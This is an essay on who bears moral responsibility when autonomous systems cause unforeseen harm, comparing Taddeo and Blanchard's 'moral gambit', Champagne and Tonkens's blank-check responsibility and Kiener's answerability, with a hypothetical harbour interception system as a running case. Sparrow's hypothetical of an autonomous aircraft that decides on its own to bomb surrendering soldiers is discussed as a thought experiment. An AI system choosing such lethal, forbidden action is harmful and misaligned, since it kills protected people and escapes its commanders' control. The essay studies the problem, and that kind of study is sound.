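# Moral gambits: accepting responsibility in advance for high-risk autonomous systems

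## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does unforeseen harm

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and performs actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, lift controllers that decide where idle lifts should wait, and software agents that carry out tasks online. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without another agent's intervention.

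After an accident with an ordinary machine, people look for a user who mishandled it or a manufacturer who built it badly. An autonomous system can injure someone even when the user followed the instructions and every part worked, through an action that no one intended or foresaw. This is most awkward for the deployer, the person or organisation that decides to put the system into use. Deployers usually have to make this decision knowing that some surprise is possible.

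### Why a working machine can surprise its makers

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, traced the problem to how engineers build machines that learn. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction, so someone can find and correct a faulty line. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers. Nobody can read rules off that table, so engineers can only run test cases and watch the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, may also continue after the machine enters service.

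One of Matthias's examples is a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, it should learn to keep idle lifts there, then change back afterwards. It learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. One mistake might strand an executive for half an hour, and the missed meeting might cost a great deal of money. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but this doesn't guarantee how long a particular passenger will wait on a particular day.

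Many systems stop learning before deployment but can still behave unexpectedly, because their behaviour depends on what their sensors pick up, and no test team can list every combination of weather, traffic and human behaviour. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) uses two terms from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A machine has "emergent" autonomy if its behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. It has "strong" autonomy if it can act for its own reasons, in light of its own experience. Emergent autonomy is enough to cause unforeseen harm, and accepting that a machine has it does not require believing that machines have wills.

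Unforeseen behaviour differs from a malfunction. Matthias uses a candle to show how people have traditionally assigned responsibility. If a candle burns normally and sets the owner's house on fire, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. The owner has control because they know what to expect from instructions, whether written or merely understood.

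Matthias imagines a robot dog that adjusts its own gait to save battery power. It starts galloping through the flat because that is efficient, runs into a small child and injures him. If the accident had happened because a worker fitted a leg carelessly and it jammed, the case would be like that of the exploding candle. But the dog was doing what it was built to do, which was to find an efficient gait.

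The line between unforeseeable harm and negligence is less clear than the example suggests. A careful maker might well have thought about the system's speed in a room with children, and people sometimes say that nobody could have known about a risk when nobody checked for it. Such cases are ordinary negligence. The hard cases are those in which a system does unforeseen harm even though its makers and deployers tested it with reasonable care.

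### The conditions for responsibility, and the gap

Philosophers usually tie moral responsibility for an outcome to some version of four conditions. The galloping dog shows what happens to each.

| Condition | What it requires | The parents who switched on the robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person meant to bring about the effect | Fails: they wanted a toy to amuse the child |
| Causation | The person's decision led to the effect | Holds only loosely: they started the dog, but its gait came from learning that they did not direct |
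| Understanding of consequences | The person could grasp the likely effects and their moral importance | Fails for this accident; they may have known in a general way that moving machines can hurt people |
| Choice | The person could have acted otherwise | Holds: they could have left the dog in its box |

Accounts differ on how many conditions moral responsibility requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses three, causation, autonomy and knowledge, while many philosophers use only two, control and awareness. The intention condition also needs a loose reading, because a strict one would excuse careless drivers, who do not mean to hit anyone.

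People can intend an act without intending the harm it causes. The parents meant to start the dog, and starting it led to the injury, but they did not necessarily mean to injure the child. Programmers, testers and sellers also contributed, and perhaps none of them did anything that looked wrong at the time.

Most of the argument over responsibility for unforeseen harm is about what the person who acted understood. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man, John, who presses what he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how exact his foresight would have to be. Some say he must have believed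 that Mary might break an arm, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The dispute matters to deployers of autonomous systems because they can rarely predict the particular accident but can nearly always predict the general kind.

Matthias holds that responsibility requires control, and concludes that learning machines open a responsibility gap, in which a system does harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being morally responsible for it. Blameless accidents are much older than learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will multiply as machines take over more tasks. Society can either stop using the machines, which he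 thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends this worry to AI agents, arguing that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because its users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap in most such cases. They hold that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the results.

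### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the problem to argue against a whole class of weapons. He starts from the premise that, for a war to be just, someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. He thinks combatants owe this much even to their enemies, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

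He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft itself decides to attack, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and there is no targeting error or confusion in the orders. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would bring a war crimes charge, and he asks whom they should charge when the aircraft made the decision.

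The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. If the machine can learn, it may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. But a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon really does choose, the officer's order influences the attack without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the weapon's choice.

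The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Its owners could lock it up or scrap it, but in Sparrow's view this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. The nearest human parallel he finds is the child soldier, who makes decisions that no commander fully controls but is too young to bear full responsibility for them.

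In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) describe a dilemma in which blaming the machine is irrational and blaming a person who had no part in the act is unfair. Sparrow concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical because it wrongs either the casualties, for whose deaths no one is responsible, or the officer, who takes the blame for something beyond the officer's control.

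Some recent writers are more willing to hold the machine itself accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends ways for the state and third parties to do this, or to hold an associated entity such as its owner accountable. This might get victims compensated, but it would not provide what Sparrow was looking for, a culprit whose punishment would be meaningful.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer cases than its conclusion may suggest. The surrendering soldiers in his example die because a machine with something like strong autonomy decides to kill them. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being hard to predict, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and the officer who takes the risk remains responsible. Systems with merely emergent autonomy seem to belong in this category. The question for their deployers is then what responsibility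 they take on by knowingly running a risk that no one can fully describe.

### Blame, answers and payment

"Responsible" has several meanings, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Suppose a woman walks her dog on a lead that looks sound and came from a good shop. The lead snaps because of a hidden flaw, and the dog runs into the road and knocks down a cyclist.

- **Blameworthiness** means being a fitting target of moral blame. Many philosophers explain it through resentment, which is fitting, on one account in *Moral Responsibility*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when someone has shown an objectionable lack of concern for others. The dog owner was careful. She is not blameworthy.
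- **Answerability** is the duty to explain one's part in a harm to those entitled to ask, and it may bring duties to apologise and to prevent a repetition. The cyclist can fairly expect the owner to stop, say what happened and replace the lead. If she shrugged and walked on, that would be a fresh wrong.
- **Liability** is exposure to a sanction or to a duty to pay. Under some legal systems the owner must pay for the cyclist's injuries however careful she was. Lawyers call this strict liability, because it does not depend on fault.

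Philosophers use the term "answerability" differently, and some require that the harm reflect the person's judgment in some way. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, drops that requirement. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she fully met that obligation and was unlucky. The answer she owes can sometimes be little more than that she did her best and failed.

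Sparrow's argument involves both sides of this distinction. His claim that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why is a demand for answers, while his claim that it would be unfair to punish the officer is about blame and sanctions. Someone could owe the relatives an answer without deserving punishment. That narrows the gap, though it would not fully satisfy Sparrow, who also wants war crimes to end in prosecutions. Researchers have begun to distinguish between these gaps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, lists the lack of anyone to blame separately from the lack of anyone who can explain a decision.

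### The harbour officer's decision

Suppose the deployer is a security officer at a commercial harbour who has reason to fear an attack by unmanned boats carrying explosives. The officer can switch on a system that finds such boats in the harbour approaches and disables them without anyone approving each interception. The system is called non-lethal because its purpose is to stop boats without killing or permanently injuring anyone. People could still die, for example if it disabled a crewed boat by mistake.

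Suppose a fishing skipper with an injured deckhand aboard heads for the quay at full speed at night. The boat's electrics have failed, so it shows no lights and sends no radio signal. If the system disables the boat because a technician left a camera caked in salt, that is ordinary negligence. But even with a clean camera and thorough testing, the system may disable the boat because a dark, fast, silent boat resembles an attacker. The system would then be working exactly as designed, and the injured deckhand would be left adrift.

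The officer did not intend this and could not have foreseen that it would happen to this boat on this night. But the officer knew that a crewed boat might be stopped some day, and was free to leave the system off.

A moral gambit is the voluntary decision to design, develop or deploy a system whose effects cannot all be foreseen, while accepting responsibility for those effects in advance. The person who makes it hopes that no unforeseen harm will follow. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, class it among attempts to close the responsibility gap by having a person willingly take responsibility.

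Before touching the switch, the officer needs to know what accepting responsibility in advance would cover, and whether accepting blame can make a careful person blameworthy. The officer also has to estimate how much harm the system might do and how much it might prevent, and decide whether it is acceptable to expose fishing crews to a risk they never agreed to. The officer's superiors must decide whether they can fairly ask this officer to accept responsibility, and what information, powers and legal protection they owe in return. If a crewed boat ends up adrift, an inquiry will have to judge the decision by what the officer knew that night, and someone will have to make sure the skipper and the deckhand get what the officer and the harbour owe them.

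## What a person accepts in a moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard introduced the term "moral gambit" in 2022. They were asking how anyone could be responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions when nobody can foresee all of them. Champagne and Tonkens had proposed a similar idea, "blank-check responsibility", in 2013. In both proposals, a person accepts responsibility before anything has gone wrong. The main disagreements are over whether taking a job can count as accepting this responsibility, and how closely the person must be connected to the harm.

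### Why Taddeo and Blanchard turn to acceptance

Taddeo and Blanchard hold that only human beings can be morally responsible for what a weapon does. They want to be able to name the individuals responsible, so blaming an army or a company is not enough. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an interview about Taddeo's later book, Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025) quote the Nuremberg judgment that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities".

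Other philosophers have suggested treating the whole organisation as a group that has intentions and can bear blame for acting on them. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that many people work on an autonomous weapon and some of them may not know what the finished system is for, so blaming the group would also blame members who never shared its intention.

Armies already pass responsibility up the chain of command, on the assumption that senior officers have more authority and better information than the people below them. With autonomous weapons, a junior officer who knows the machine and the terrain may understand the risk better than a general who has read a one-page summary. The law also holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates, and a commander may not have such control over an unpredictable machine.

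Another approach is to hold everyone who contributed to a harm responsible, whether or not they were at fault. Taddeo and Blanchard see this as a way to give all of them an incentive to take more care next time. But it deliberately avoids blaming or praising anyone, and they think blame is part of what makes up for a wrong.

### The argument, step by step

The proposed alternative is "meaningful moral responsibility", which must be justified, fair and accepted. It is justified if the person intended the action and their decision helped to cause the effect. It is fair if the person had enough information, and understood the situation well enough, to weigh the alternatives. To accept it, the person must take any praise or blame as a judgment of their own character. A minister who resigns over a scandal in an office she never visited has not accepted responsibility in this sense if she accepts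 the political consequences without thinking any worse of herself.

Taddeo and Blanchard regard this kind of responsibility as a precondition for using an autonomous weapon, because accepting it shows a minimum of care for the people the weapon may harm. They agree with Sparrow on this point.

Unforeseen harm does not fit the definition. Nobody intends an action that nobody foresaw, so responsibility for it would not be justified. It would not be fair either, because no amount of information would let a deployer list everything the system might do and rule out the bad actions. Taddeo and Blanchard admit both points and say it would be wrong to ask people to take meaningful responsibility for every unpredictable thing a weapon might do. In the interview with Sutcliffe, Taddeo also says that moral responsibility cannot be attributed without intention, so someone has to find a new way of assigning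 it that is still justified and fair.

The new way is to stop attributing responsibility for these effects and to let people accept it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The deployer takes meaningful responsibility for what she intends the system to do. For the harbour system, that means disabling boats that carry explosives.
2. She knows that the system may also do things that nobody predicted, and she and her institution do everything they can to limit the damage.
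3. She is free to leave the system off, and she decides to use it.
4. She accepts responsibility for the unpredicted effects as well, while hoping that there will be none.

Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that the responsibility gap can close if the deployer's intention, causal role, awareness of the risk and willingness are all present. Their argument depends mostly on willingness, because the other three conditions describe almost any careful person who uses a risky tool.

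### The limits of the gambit

A person who makes a moral gambit accepts responsibility for whatever the system may do in a specific operation, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This responsibility is very broad, but the system's capabilities limit it. For example, a system with a range of two miles cannot disable a boat five miles away. The gambit covers only the effects of using the system, so soldiers do not make one every time they take part in an operation that may go wrong. It also excludes harm caused by ordinary negligence.

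A moral gambit must be voluntary, so nobody can order another person to take one, and it cannot come automatically with a role. Someone who has no choice about using the system has not taken one. Designers and developers who knowingly work on such a system take gambits of their own, so the deployer may not be the only person who has accepted responsibility.

People who accept responsibility in advance also need full information. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm caused by military human-machine teams, holds that a person who was uninformed or misinformed cannot be morally blameworthy unless they kept themselves that way. If a manufacturer hid a bad trial result, the deployer's acceptance would therefore be a weak basis for blame. A deployer who never opened the trial report would not have that excuse.

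A moral gambit requires some uncertainty about what the system will do, so a workable reading of "full" information is that the deployer should know everything relevant that the makers and testers know, and have an honest account of what they don't know. Taddeo and Blanchard also make eight recommendations for institutions, several of which are meant to supply this information.

The theory allows the gambit only for non-lethal systems, since with lethal ones the deployer would be gambling with other people's lives. Taddeo (2024) gives the gambit a chapter in *The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence*. According to a review of the book, Modern Diplomacy's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), Taddeo still has people accept responsibility for both intended and unintended outcomes, and still rules this out for lethal weapons.

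### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens start from the dilemma they find in Sparrow, in which neither the machine nor a person can properly take the blame. They agree that assigning the blame to a commanding officer would be unfair, but they think the officer could fairly volunteer to take it.

In the 2013 version, the decision to deploy might rest with a president or a general. Anyone who wants that post has to agree to take the blame for whatever the machines do in war. This agreement is a blank check because the office-holder signs it without knowing how much blame will follow. They get the prestige of high rank and in return accept that events no one can predict may limit their freedom. The agreement does not oblige a president to use the robots, but a president who uses them is punished if they commit an atrocity, for example with loss of office, a fine or prison.

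The signer does not need to have caused the harm in any other way. Champagne and Tonkens compare the connection between the signer and the harm to the one between a word and what it stands for. The word "chair" has no natural tie to chairs and refers to them only because speakers agree that it does. Champagne and Tonkens think an agreement can tie a person to a robot's acts in the same way. They concede that scapegoating uses the same mechanism, but on their account the signer, unlike a scapegoat, gives informed consent.

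Accepting a moral gambit has been compared to the informed consent of volunteers in medical trials. The comparison shows that consent can change what it is fair to do to someone, but a trial volunteer mostly agrees to risks to their own body. A person who signs a moral gambit agrees to take blame for a robot that may injure people who agreed to nothing.

The other comparison is with a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. This is a better match, because the captain accepted the duty along with the command. But a captain can train and discipline her officers, who can also be punished for what they did, whereas the robots that worry Sparrow can ignore their orders and do not feel punishment. The captain's burden seems fair partly because she has powers that the signer of a blank check would not have.

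The signer also gets the credit if a robot does something admirable. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this is less intuitive than the transfer of blame, but they think it may be needed to make the bargain attractive. They also include some protection against pressure. Someone forced to sign is not liable, and whoever forced them arguably is. Lower-ranking soldiers could record whether they were willing to use the machines.

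An army should not deploy a system if nobody will sign to accept responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and they think widespread refusal might be enough to stop the development of these weapons. They also argue that volunteers should become scarcer after each disaster, because people in visible posts learn from what happened to their predecessors. This is their reply to the objection that the army would find a new signer each time.

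### How the blank check changed

Taddeo and Blanchard objected that the blank check assigns responsibility in name only. It selects people by their office and gives too little weight to what they intended and decided, which risks turning them into scapegoats after all.

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, reply that social practices can adapt, so a responsibility that looks nominal now might later seem natural. This answer is rather weak, since a practice can become familiar and still be unfair. Two changes to their proposal give a better answer. The proposal now covers robots of every kind, and the person who signs also switches the robot on. Because the robot stays off until someone has publicly vouched for it, the harm could not have happened without the signer. They describe this as a weaker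 causal condition, which brings them closer to Taddeo and Blanchard, and they borrow the phrase "moral gambit" for what the signer does.

Taddeo and Blanchard still disagree with Champagne and Tonkens about whether taking a job can mean accepting responsibility for harm done by a robot. Champagne and Tonkens think it is unjust to blame people who were "voluntold", or pushed into volunteering by others. But they hold that someone who takes a job with a clear code of conduct has accepted the duties in it, which may include answering for such harm.

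The stricter rule seems right here because both proposals depend so much on information. Someone who takes a harbour job in January, with a clause about "any autonomous systems the port may acquire", cannot know much about a system the port buys in June. The job can include a duty to decide whether to use the system, but it cannot settle that decision in advance.

| | Moral gambit | Blank-check responsibility |
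|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | Anyone who knowingly designs, develops or deploys the system | In 2013, a high office-holder; in 2023, whoever activates the robot |
| Whether refusal is possible | Yes; no one can order it, and it cannot come with a role | Yes; but taking an office or job with clear terms can count as acceptance |
| Scope | Foreseen and unforeseen effects of a specific operation | Whatever the robots do, including kinds of harm that nobody has seen before |
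| Systems | Non-lethal autonomous weapon systems | Robots that make their own choices but cannot suffer, lethal ones included |
| Causal link | Needed: the person's decision contributes to the effect | In 2013, not needed beyond the agreement; in 2023, activation is enough |
| What follows after harm | Moral blame as a judgment of the person's character; the institution provides redress separately | Blame and punishment |

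### Does consent make the blame fair?

Blame can be unfair because it wrongs a person by imposing something they never agreed to, or because it does not match what they did. Consent removes the first kind of unfairness, but it is less clear that it affects the second.

If a man offers to serve his sister's prison sentence and the court lets him, he cannot complain, because it was his idea. But he still does not deserve the sentence, and his sister's victim could reasonably object that the wrong person is in prison.

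Champagne and Tonkens agree that willingness alone does not make a person responsible. A Hollywood celebrity cannot become responsible for the genocide in Darfur by asking to go to jail for it, because the offer comes afterwards and the celebrity has no connection to the crime. Nor can a person become responsible for whatever the Pope does tomorrow by announcing it today. That offer comes in time, but the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. So on their account, consent works only if the person gives it before the outcome is known and while the robot can still be left switched off, and only if no one else is already responsible in the ordinary way. Kiener goes further and argues that even when these conditions are met, no declaration can make blame fitting where there is no fault.

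The same difficulty affects Taddeo and Blanchard's argument. They said that responsibility for unforeseen effects would be unjustified because no one intended them, and unfair because no one could have known enough. An officer who accepts responsibility in advance still doesn't intend those effects, and knows no more about tonight's fishing boat than an officer who refuses.

On one reading of the gambit, acceptance makes up for the missing intention and knowledge. Responsibility for the unforeseen effects would then have only one of the three marks, so it would not be meaningful by Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition.

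On a more charitable reading, the officer is responsible for deciding to run the risk. The officer intended to switch the system on and knew it might surprise everyone. Judged as a decision about risk, switching it on can be both justified and fair. This reading also fits a distinction Champagne and Tonkens draw. They would not blame an engineer for a danger nobody had any idea of, but a person who activates an autonomous robot knows it could do harm, even without knowing how.

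On this reading, though, it is unclear what acceptance adds. Miller (2025), writing about lethal autonomous weapons, doubts that there is a moral responsibility gap. He holds politicians and commanders responsible for the bad outcomes if they deployed a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share in that responsibility, which does not depend on anyone having accepted it in advance.

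In a hypothetical case, two officers have the same training and the same test reports. One signs a statement accepting responsibility and switches the system on. The other switches it on without signing and says, "I accept nothing." Both systems disable a fishing boat. Responsibility can't depend on acceptance, because then the second officer could escape it just by refusing. Most people would probably think the second officer's conduct was, if anything, worse.

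Taddeo and Blanchard, as well as Champagne and Tonkens, could reply that the second officer should never have been able to use the system. This is a good reply, but it makes acceptance a condition for permission to deploy. Any later blame would then depend mainly on what the officer knew and chose.

Acceptance can still be useful as a condition of this kind because it makes the deployer think about the risk while there is still time to stop, and gives them a personal reason to ask for more testing. Champagne and Tonkens emphasize this, arguing that someone who vouches for a robot has promised that it will behave well, which goes beyond the hope that everyone shares.

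They also consider the worry that such promises would make people too cautious to use machines that could save lives. They answer that less autonomous machines could provide most or all of the same benefits. This is true for some tasks, but a person who has to approve each interception may be too slow when several explosive boats arrive at once.

Including new kinds of harm is harder to defend. Champagne and Tonkens say the deployer agrees to answer for these too, but someone who knows only that something new might happen knows very little. The further a harm is from anything the deployer could have considered, the more the argument for blame depends on the signature alone, and the more the situation resembles that of the man in his sister's cell.

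### The two proposals at the harbour

Under Taddeo and Blanchard's rules, the harbour cannot write the gambit into the security officer's contract or order the officer to take it on the night of a threat. The officer has to be able to say no and leave the system off. Before deciding, the officer should see how the system performed in tests with small, dark, silent boats and learn which conditions the testers never tried.

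If the officer accepts, the acceptance covers the fishing boat left adrift and, if the delay proves fatal, the injured deckhand's death. Someone should point out the possible death, because an officer who hears the word "non-lethal" could easily miss it. The acceptance does not cover the camera caked in salt, though the officer would still be at fault in the ordinary way if checking the camera was the officer's job.

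It is less clear how long the acceptance lasts. Guarding the harbour over one weekend, after a specific warning, looks like a specific operation. Leaving the system on all winter does not, because the weather, traffic and threat will change, and what the officer knew in November may be out of date by February. The simplest solution would be for the officer to decide again whenever conditions change in a way that matters.

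The original blank check would place responsibility higher up, perhaps with the head of the port authority, who would have agreed to these terms when they took the job. The officer on duty could record an objection. In the later version, the officer who flips the switch signs instead.

The harbour may not need a blank check, though. Champagne and Tonkens designed it for machines that choose their own ends and can reject their orders. They say people remain responsible for simpler military robots in the usual ways. For instance, someone who activates a robot is responsible for it. The harbour system only searches for boats of a certain kind and stops them, so on this view the officer would be responsible for using it even without signing one.

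Under the blank check, the harbour must leave the system off if every officer on the roster declines. It could instead send out patrol boats, whose crews would have to approach the explosive boats themselves, or use a version of the system that waits for a person to approve each interception.

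## What accepting responsibility in advance can and cannot create

People can change duties and permissions by what they say, an ability philosophers call a normative power. A woman who promises to drive a friend to the hospital takes on a duty to do so, and a patient who consents to surgery permits what would otherwise be an assault. Whether someone can use this power by saying "I accept responsibility for whatever this system does" depends on what she means by responsibility. She can probably bind herself to explain a harm and help repair it, but she probably cannot make herself deserve blame for it.

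### Blame needs a fault

Kiener's 2022 objection to the blank check also applies to moral gambits. Suppose a deployer accepts blame in advance and the system then hurts someone. If she was at fault, she deserves blame with or without the declaration. If she was not, blame is not fitting, and having declared that she would accept it does not change that.

Kiener defines fault as doing something harmful or wrong, or failing to do something required, without a justification or an excuse. A deployer has a justification if using the system was the best thing to do, all things considered. She has an excuse if, for example, she did not know an important fact and her ignorance was not her own doing. So she can cause harm, or take a risk that turns out badly, without being at fault.

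Philosophers disagree about what blame is, but Kiener argues that the main theories all tie it to fault. Some treat blame as a negative moral judgment, which has to be about something the person did wrong. Others treat it as anger or resentment, which is out of place toward someone who acted well. A third view is that blaming people means changing one's relationship with them, for instance by no longer counting them as friends, and faultless conduct gives no reason to do that. Without fault, only sadness or disappointment remains. Kiener thinks people can't become fitting objects of blame by declaring themselves worthy of it, just as they can't become fitting objects of hatred that way.

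People who are at fault can be held responsible whether or not they accepted responsibility in advance. In 2018 a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Champagne and Tonkens recount that Rafaela Vasquez, the person behind the wheel, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and they did not have to show that Vasquez had accepted responsibility beforehand.

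Champagne and Tonkens reply to Kiener that a weaker, indirect kind of fault is enough if the person agreed to it, and that switching on the robot creates this fault. But switching on the robot only makes the person part of the cause. If a guest crashes on the way home from a dinner party, the crash wouldn't have happened without the dinner, but nobody thinks the host was at fault.

A better reply is that the fault lies in the decision to run the risk, since the deployer knew the system might hurt someone and used it anyway. We can test how far this reply holds by comparing two nights at the harbour. On the first, the officer switches the system on to impress a visiting minister, with no reported threat and the fishing fleet coming home. On the second, the police have warned that two boats full of explosives are on their way. The system has done well in tests, and the alternative is to send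 patrol crews out to meet the boats. On both nights the system disables a fishing boat by mistake.

The officer was at fault on the night of the minister's visit, and would have been even if every boat had got home safely. On the night of the warning, the officer seems to have been justified. A signature would not change either verdict. So the reply works for deployers who took a risk they should not have taken, but they would deserve blame even without the gambit. It does not work for the careful deployer with a good reason, whose case acceptance was supposed to solve. Knowingly running a risk is not always a fault, because otherwise everyone who drives to work would be at fault.

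Acceptance could create a fault indirectly if it amounts to a promise, as Champagne and Tonkens think it does. If the officer promises the skipper that the system will never touch his boat, and it does, the skipper has a new complaint. But the officer's fault was promising something that no one could guarantee, so a careful deployer should promise less.

Elinor Mason, a moral philosopher, defends a view closer to what the gambit requires. In *Ways to be Blameworthy* (2019) she describes "extended" blameworthiness, in which a person takes responsibility for something even though it is unclear whether she was responsible. Carlsson (2021), in *A Review of Elinor Mason's Ways to be Blameworthy*, discusses the example of Perdita, who loses a friend's necklace because she forgets where she put it, without being careless or meaning any harm. Mason thinks Perdita should accept her friend's blame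 and let herself feel remorse, because close relationships require this. *Between Strict Liability and Blameworthy Quality of Will*, a chapter on the same idea, adds that taking responsibility assures people we love that we respect them and take them seriously.

Carlsson objects that the friendship gives Perdita the wrong kind of reason for remorse, because it may make remorse useful without making it a fitting response to what she did. If losing the necklace does make remorse fitting, Perdita is blameworthy in the ordinary way. Carlsson also finds the practice rather harsh, since Perdita could apologise and offer to make up for the loss without anyone blaming her.

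Even if Mason is right about Perdita, the point would be hard to extend to deployers. The officer and the skipper are probably strangers, so there is no friendship to protect. Mason also relies on the fact that the forgetting comes from Perdita's own mind, whereas the mistake about the fishing boat came from a machine.

### Punishment and the problem of choice

Criminal courts sometimes convict people without proof of fault, for example shopkeepers who unknowingly sell contaminated food. Kiener considers whether a deployer could volunteer for similar treatment, but thinks it would be a bad fit because most such offences are minor and carry little stigma, while a conviction for killing soldiers who were trying to surrender would carry a great deal. He also doubts that a commander is the person who gains most from the weapon.

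Kiener's second dilemma is that a commander's consent to strict liability either leaves the burden unfair or leaves the gap open. People usually object to strict liability because it burdens someone who had no say. If the commander accepts liability once, when she takes the post, she cannot foresee what it will cover, and from then on she has no more control than anyone else under strict liability. If she can accept or refuse each time, she has enough control to make the burden fair, but she may refuse, and then nobody is liable.

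This is a good objection to the 2013 blank check, but it is less effective against a rule that the system stays off until someone accepts responsibility. Under that rule, an officer can keep refusing without creating a responsibility gap, because a system that is off cannot disable a boat. The later blank check has this rule, and Taddeo and Blanchard give the deployer still more control by limiting each gambit to a specific operation.

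The objection about blame still applies, though. A court that convicts someone of a serious crime condemns them for it. If the officer's decision was justified, that condemnation would be a mistake, however freely the officer signed. A deployer also cannot create a criminal offence by signing a form. A legislature could decide that whoever signs will lose a licence or pay a fine if things go wrong, but the officer would then be bearing a burden they had agreed to, not one they deserved.

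### A power to make oneself answerable

Kiener thinks that people involved with an AI system can take responsibility for harm it causes simply by saying so, which makes them answerable for the harm and gives them a duty to explain it.

His main argument starts from promises. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Once the woman has promised the trip to the hospital, her friend can hold her to it or let her off. The woman benefits too, because she can give her friend a kind of security that good intentions alone would not.

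Kiener sees a similar interest in people who have suffered harm. The skipper will want to know why a machine disabled his boat. Someone from the harbour might ring him out of kindness, but they would be free not to. He has an interest in being owed an explanation, and in deciding for himself when he has heard enough. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes him this unless someone takes on the duty.

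Kiener also argues from contractualism, the theory that correct moral principles are those no one could reasonably reject. A principle that lets people make themselves answerable seems hard to reasonably reject, because victims benefit and those who take on the duty do so willingly. Someone might reject a principle that exposed careful people to punishment or let anyone claim responsibility, so Kiener's version does neither.

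Only people who were involved in developing or using the system have this power. If a retired admiral with no link to the port announced he was answerable for the injured deckhand, the family might well feel insulted or suspect he was shielding someone. Among those involved, Kiener considers how close each person was to the harm and how much their contribution mattered. The officer was close to the harm, while the engineer who chose the training images two years earlier was far from it but may have contributed more to the mistake.

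Kiener argues that the victims' needs are not generally enough to create these duties on their own, because wanting someone to have a duty does not give them one. For example, a man may wish that his neighbour had a duty to paint his house, but the wish does not create the duty. Kiener allows that a serious need can sometimes oblige others to help, but he doubts that it can oblige them to apologise, because a genuine apology admits responsibility.

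In Kiener's view, people can also take on this duty after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens disagree. They call such people martyrs and think a just community should turn them away. They add that volunteers may be scarce after a disaster, and that an offer made afterwards deters nobody. The shortage of volunteers is a real problem, and Kiener concedes that his proposal may only narrow the gap. But turning people away makes sense mainly when they are asking for punishment, which an engineer who comes forward to explain what went wrong is not doing.

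Kiener is willing to make answerability a condition of some jobs because answering for a harm is less of a burden than being punished for it. Taddeo and Blanchard do not allow the moral gambit to be a condition of a job. The difference seems reasonable. A harbour's managers can fairly tell a new security officer that the job includes explaining accidents to the people hurt in them, even if the managers cannot yet say which machines will cause those accidents.

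### Answerable without accepting anything

Many philosophers object that responsibility cannot come from nothing. If nobody was responsible before, it seems odd that someone could become responsible just by speaking. In later work, Kiener largely avoids this problem by arguing that the responsibility already existed, because causing a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it if they had a duty to guard against it. He calls this strict moral answerability.

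The argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least saying sorry. Kiener applies this to a lorry driver who takes every precaution but, through no fault of his own, hits and kills a child. The next best thing the driver can do is face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again.

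Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it. Philosophers who tie answerability to a person's judgment could say that ordinary decency explains why the driver should talk to the parents. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a deployer, because walking away would be wrong on either view.

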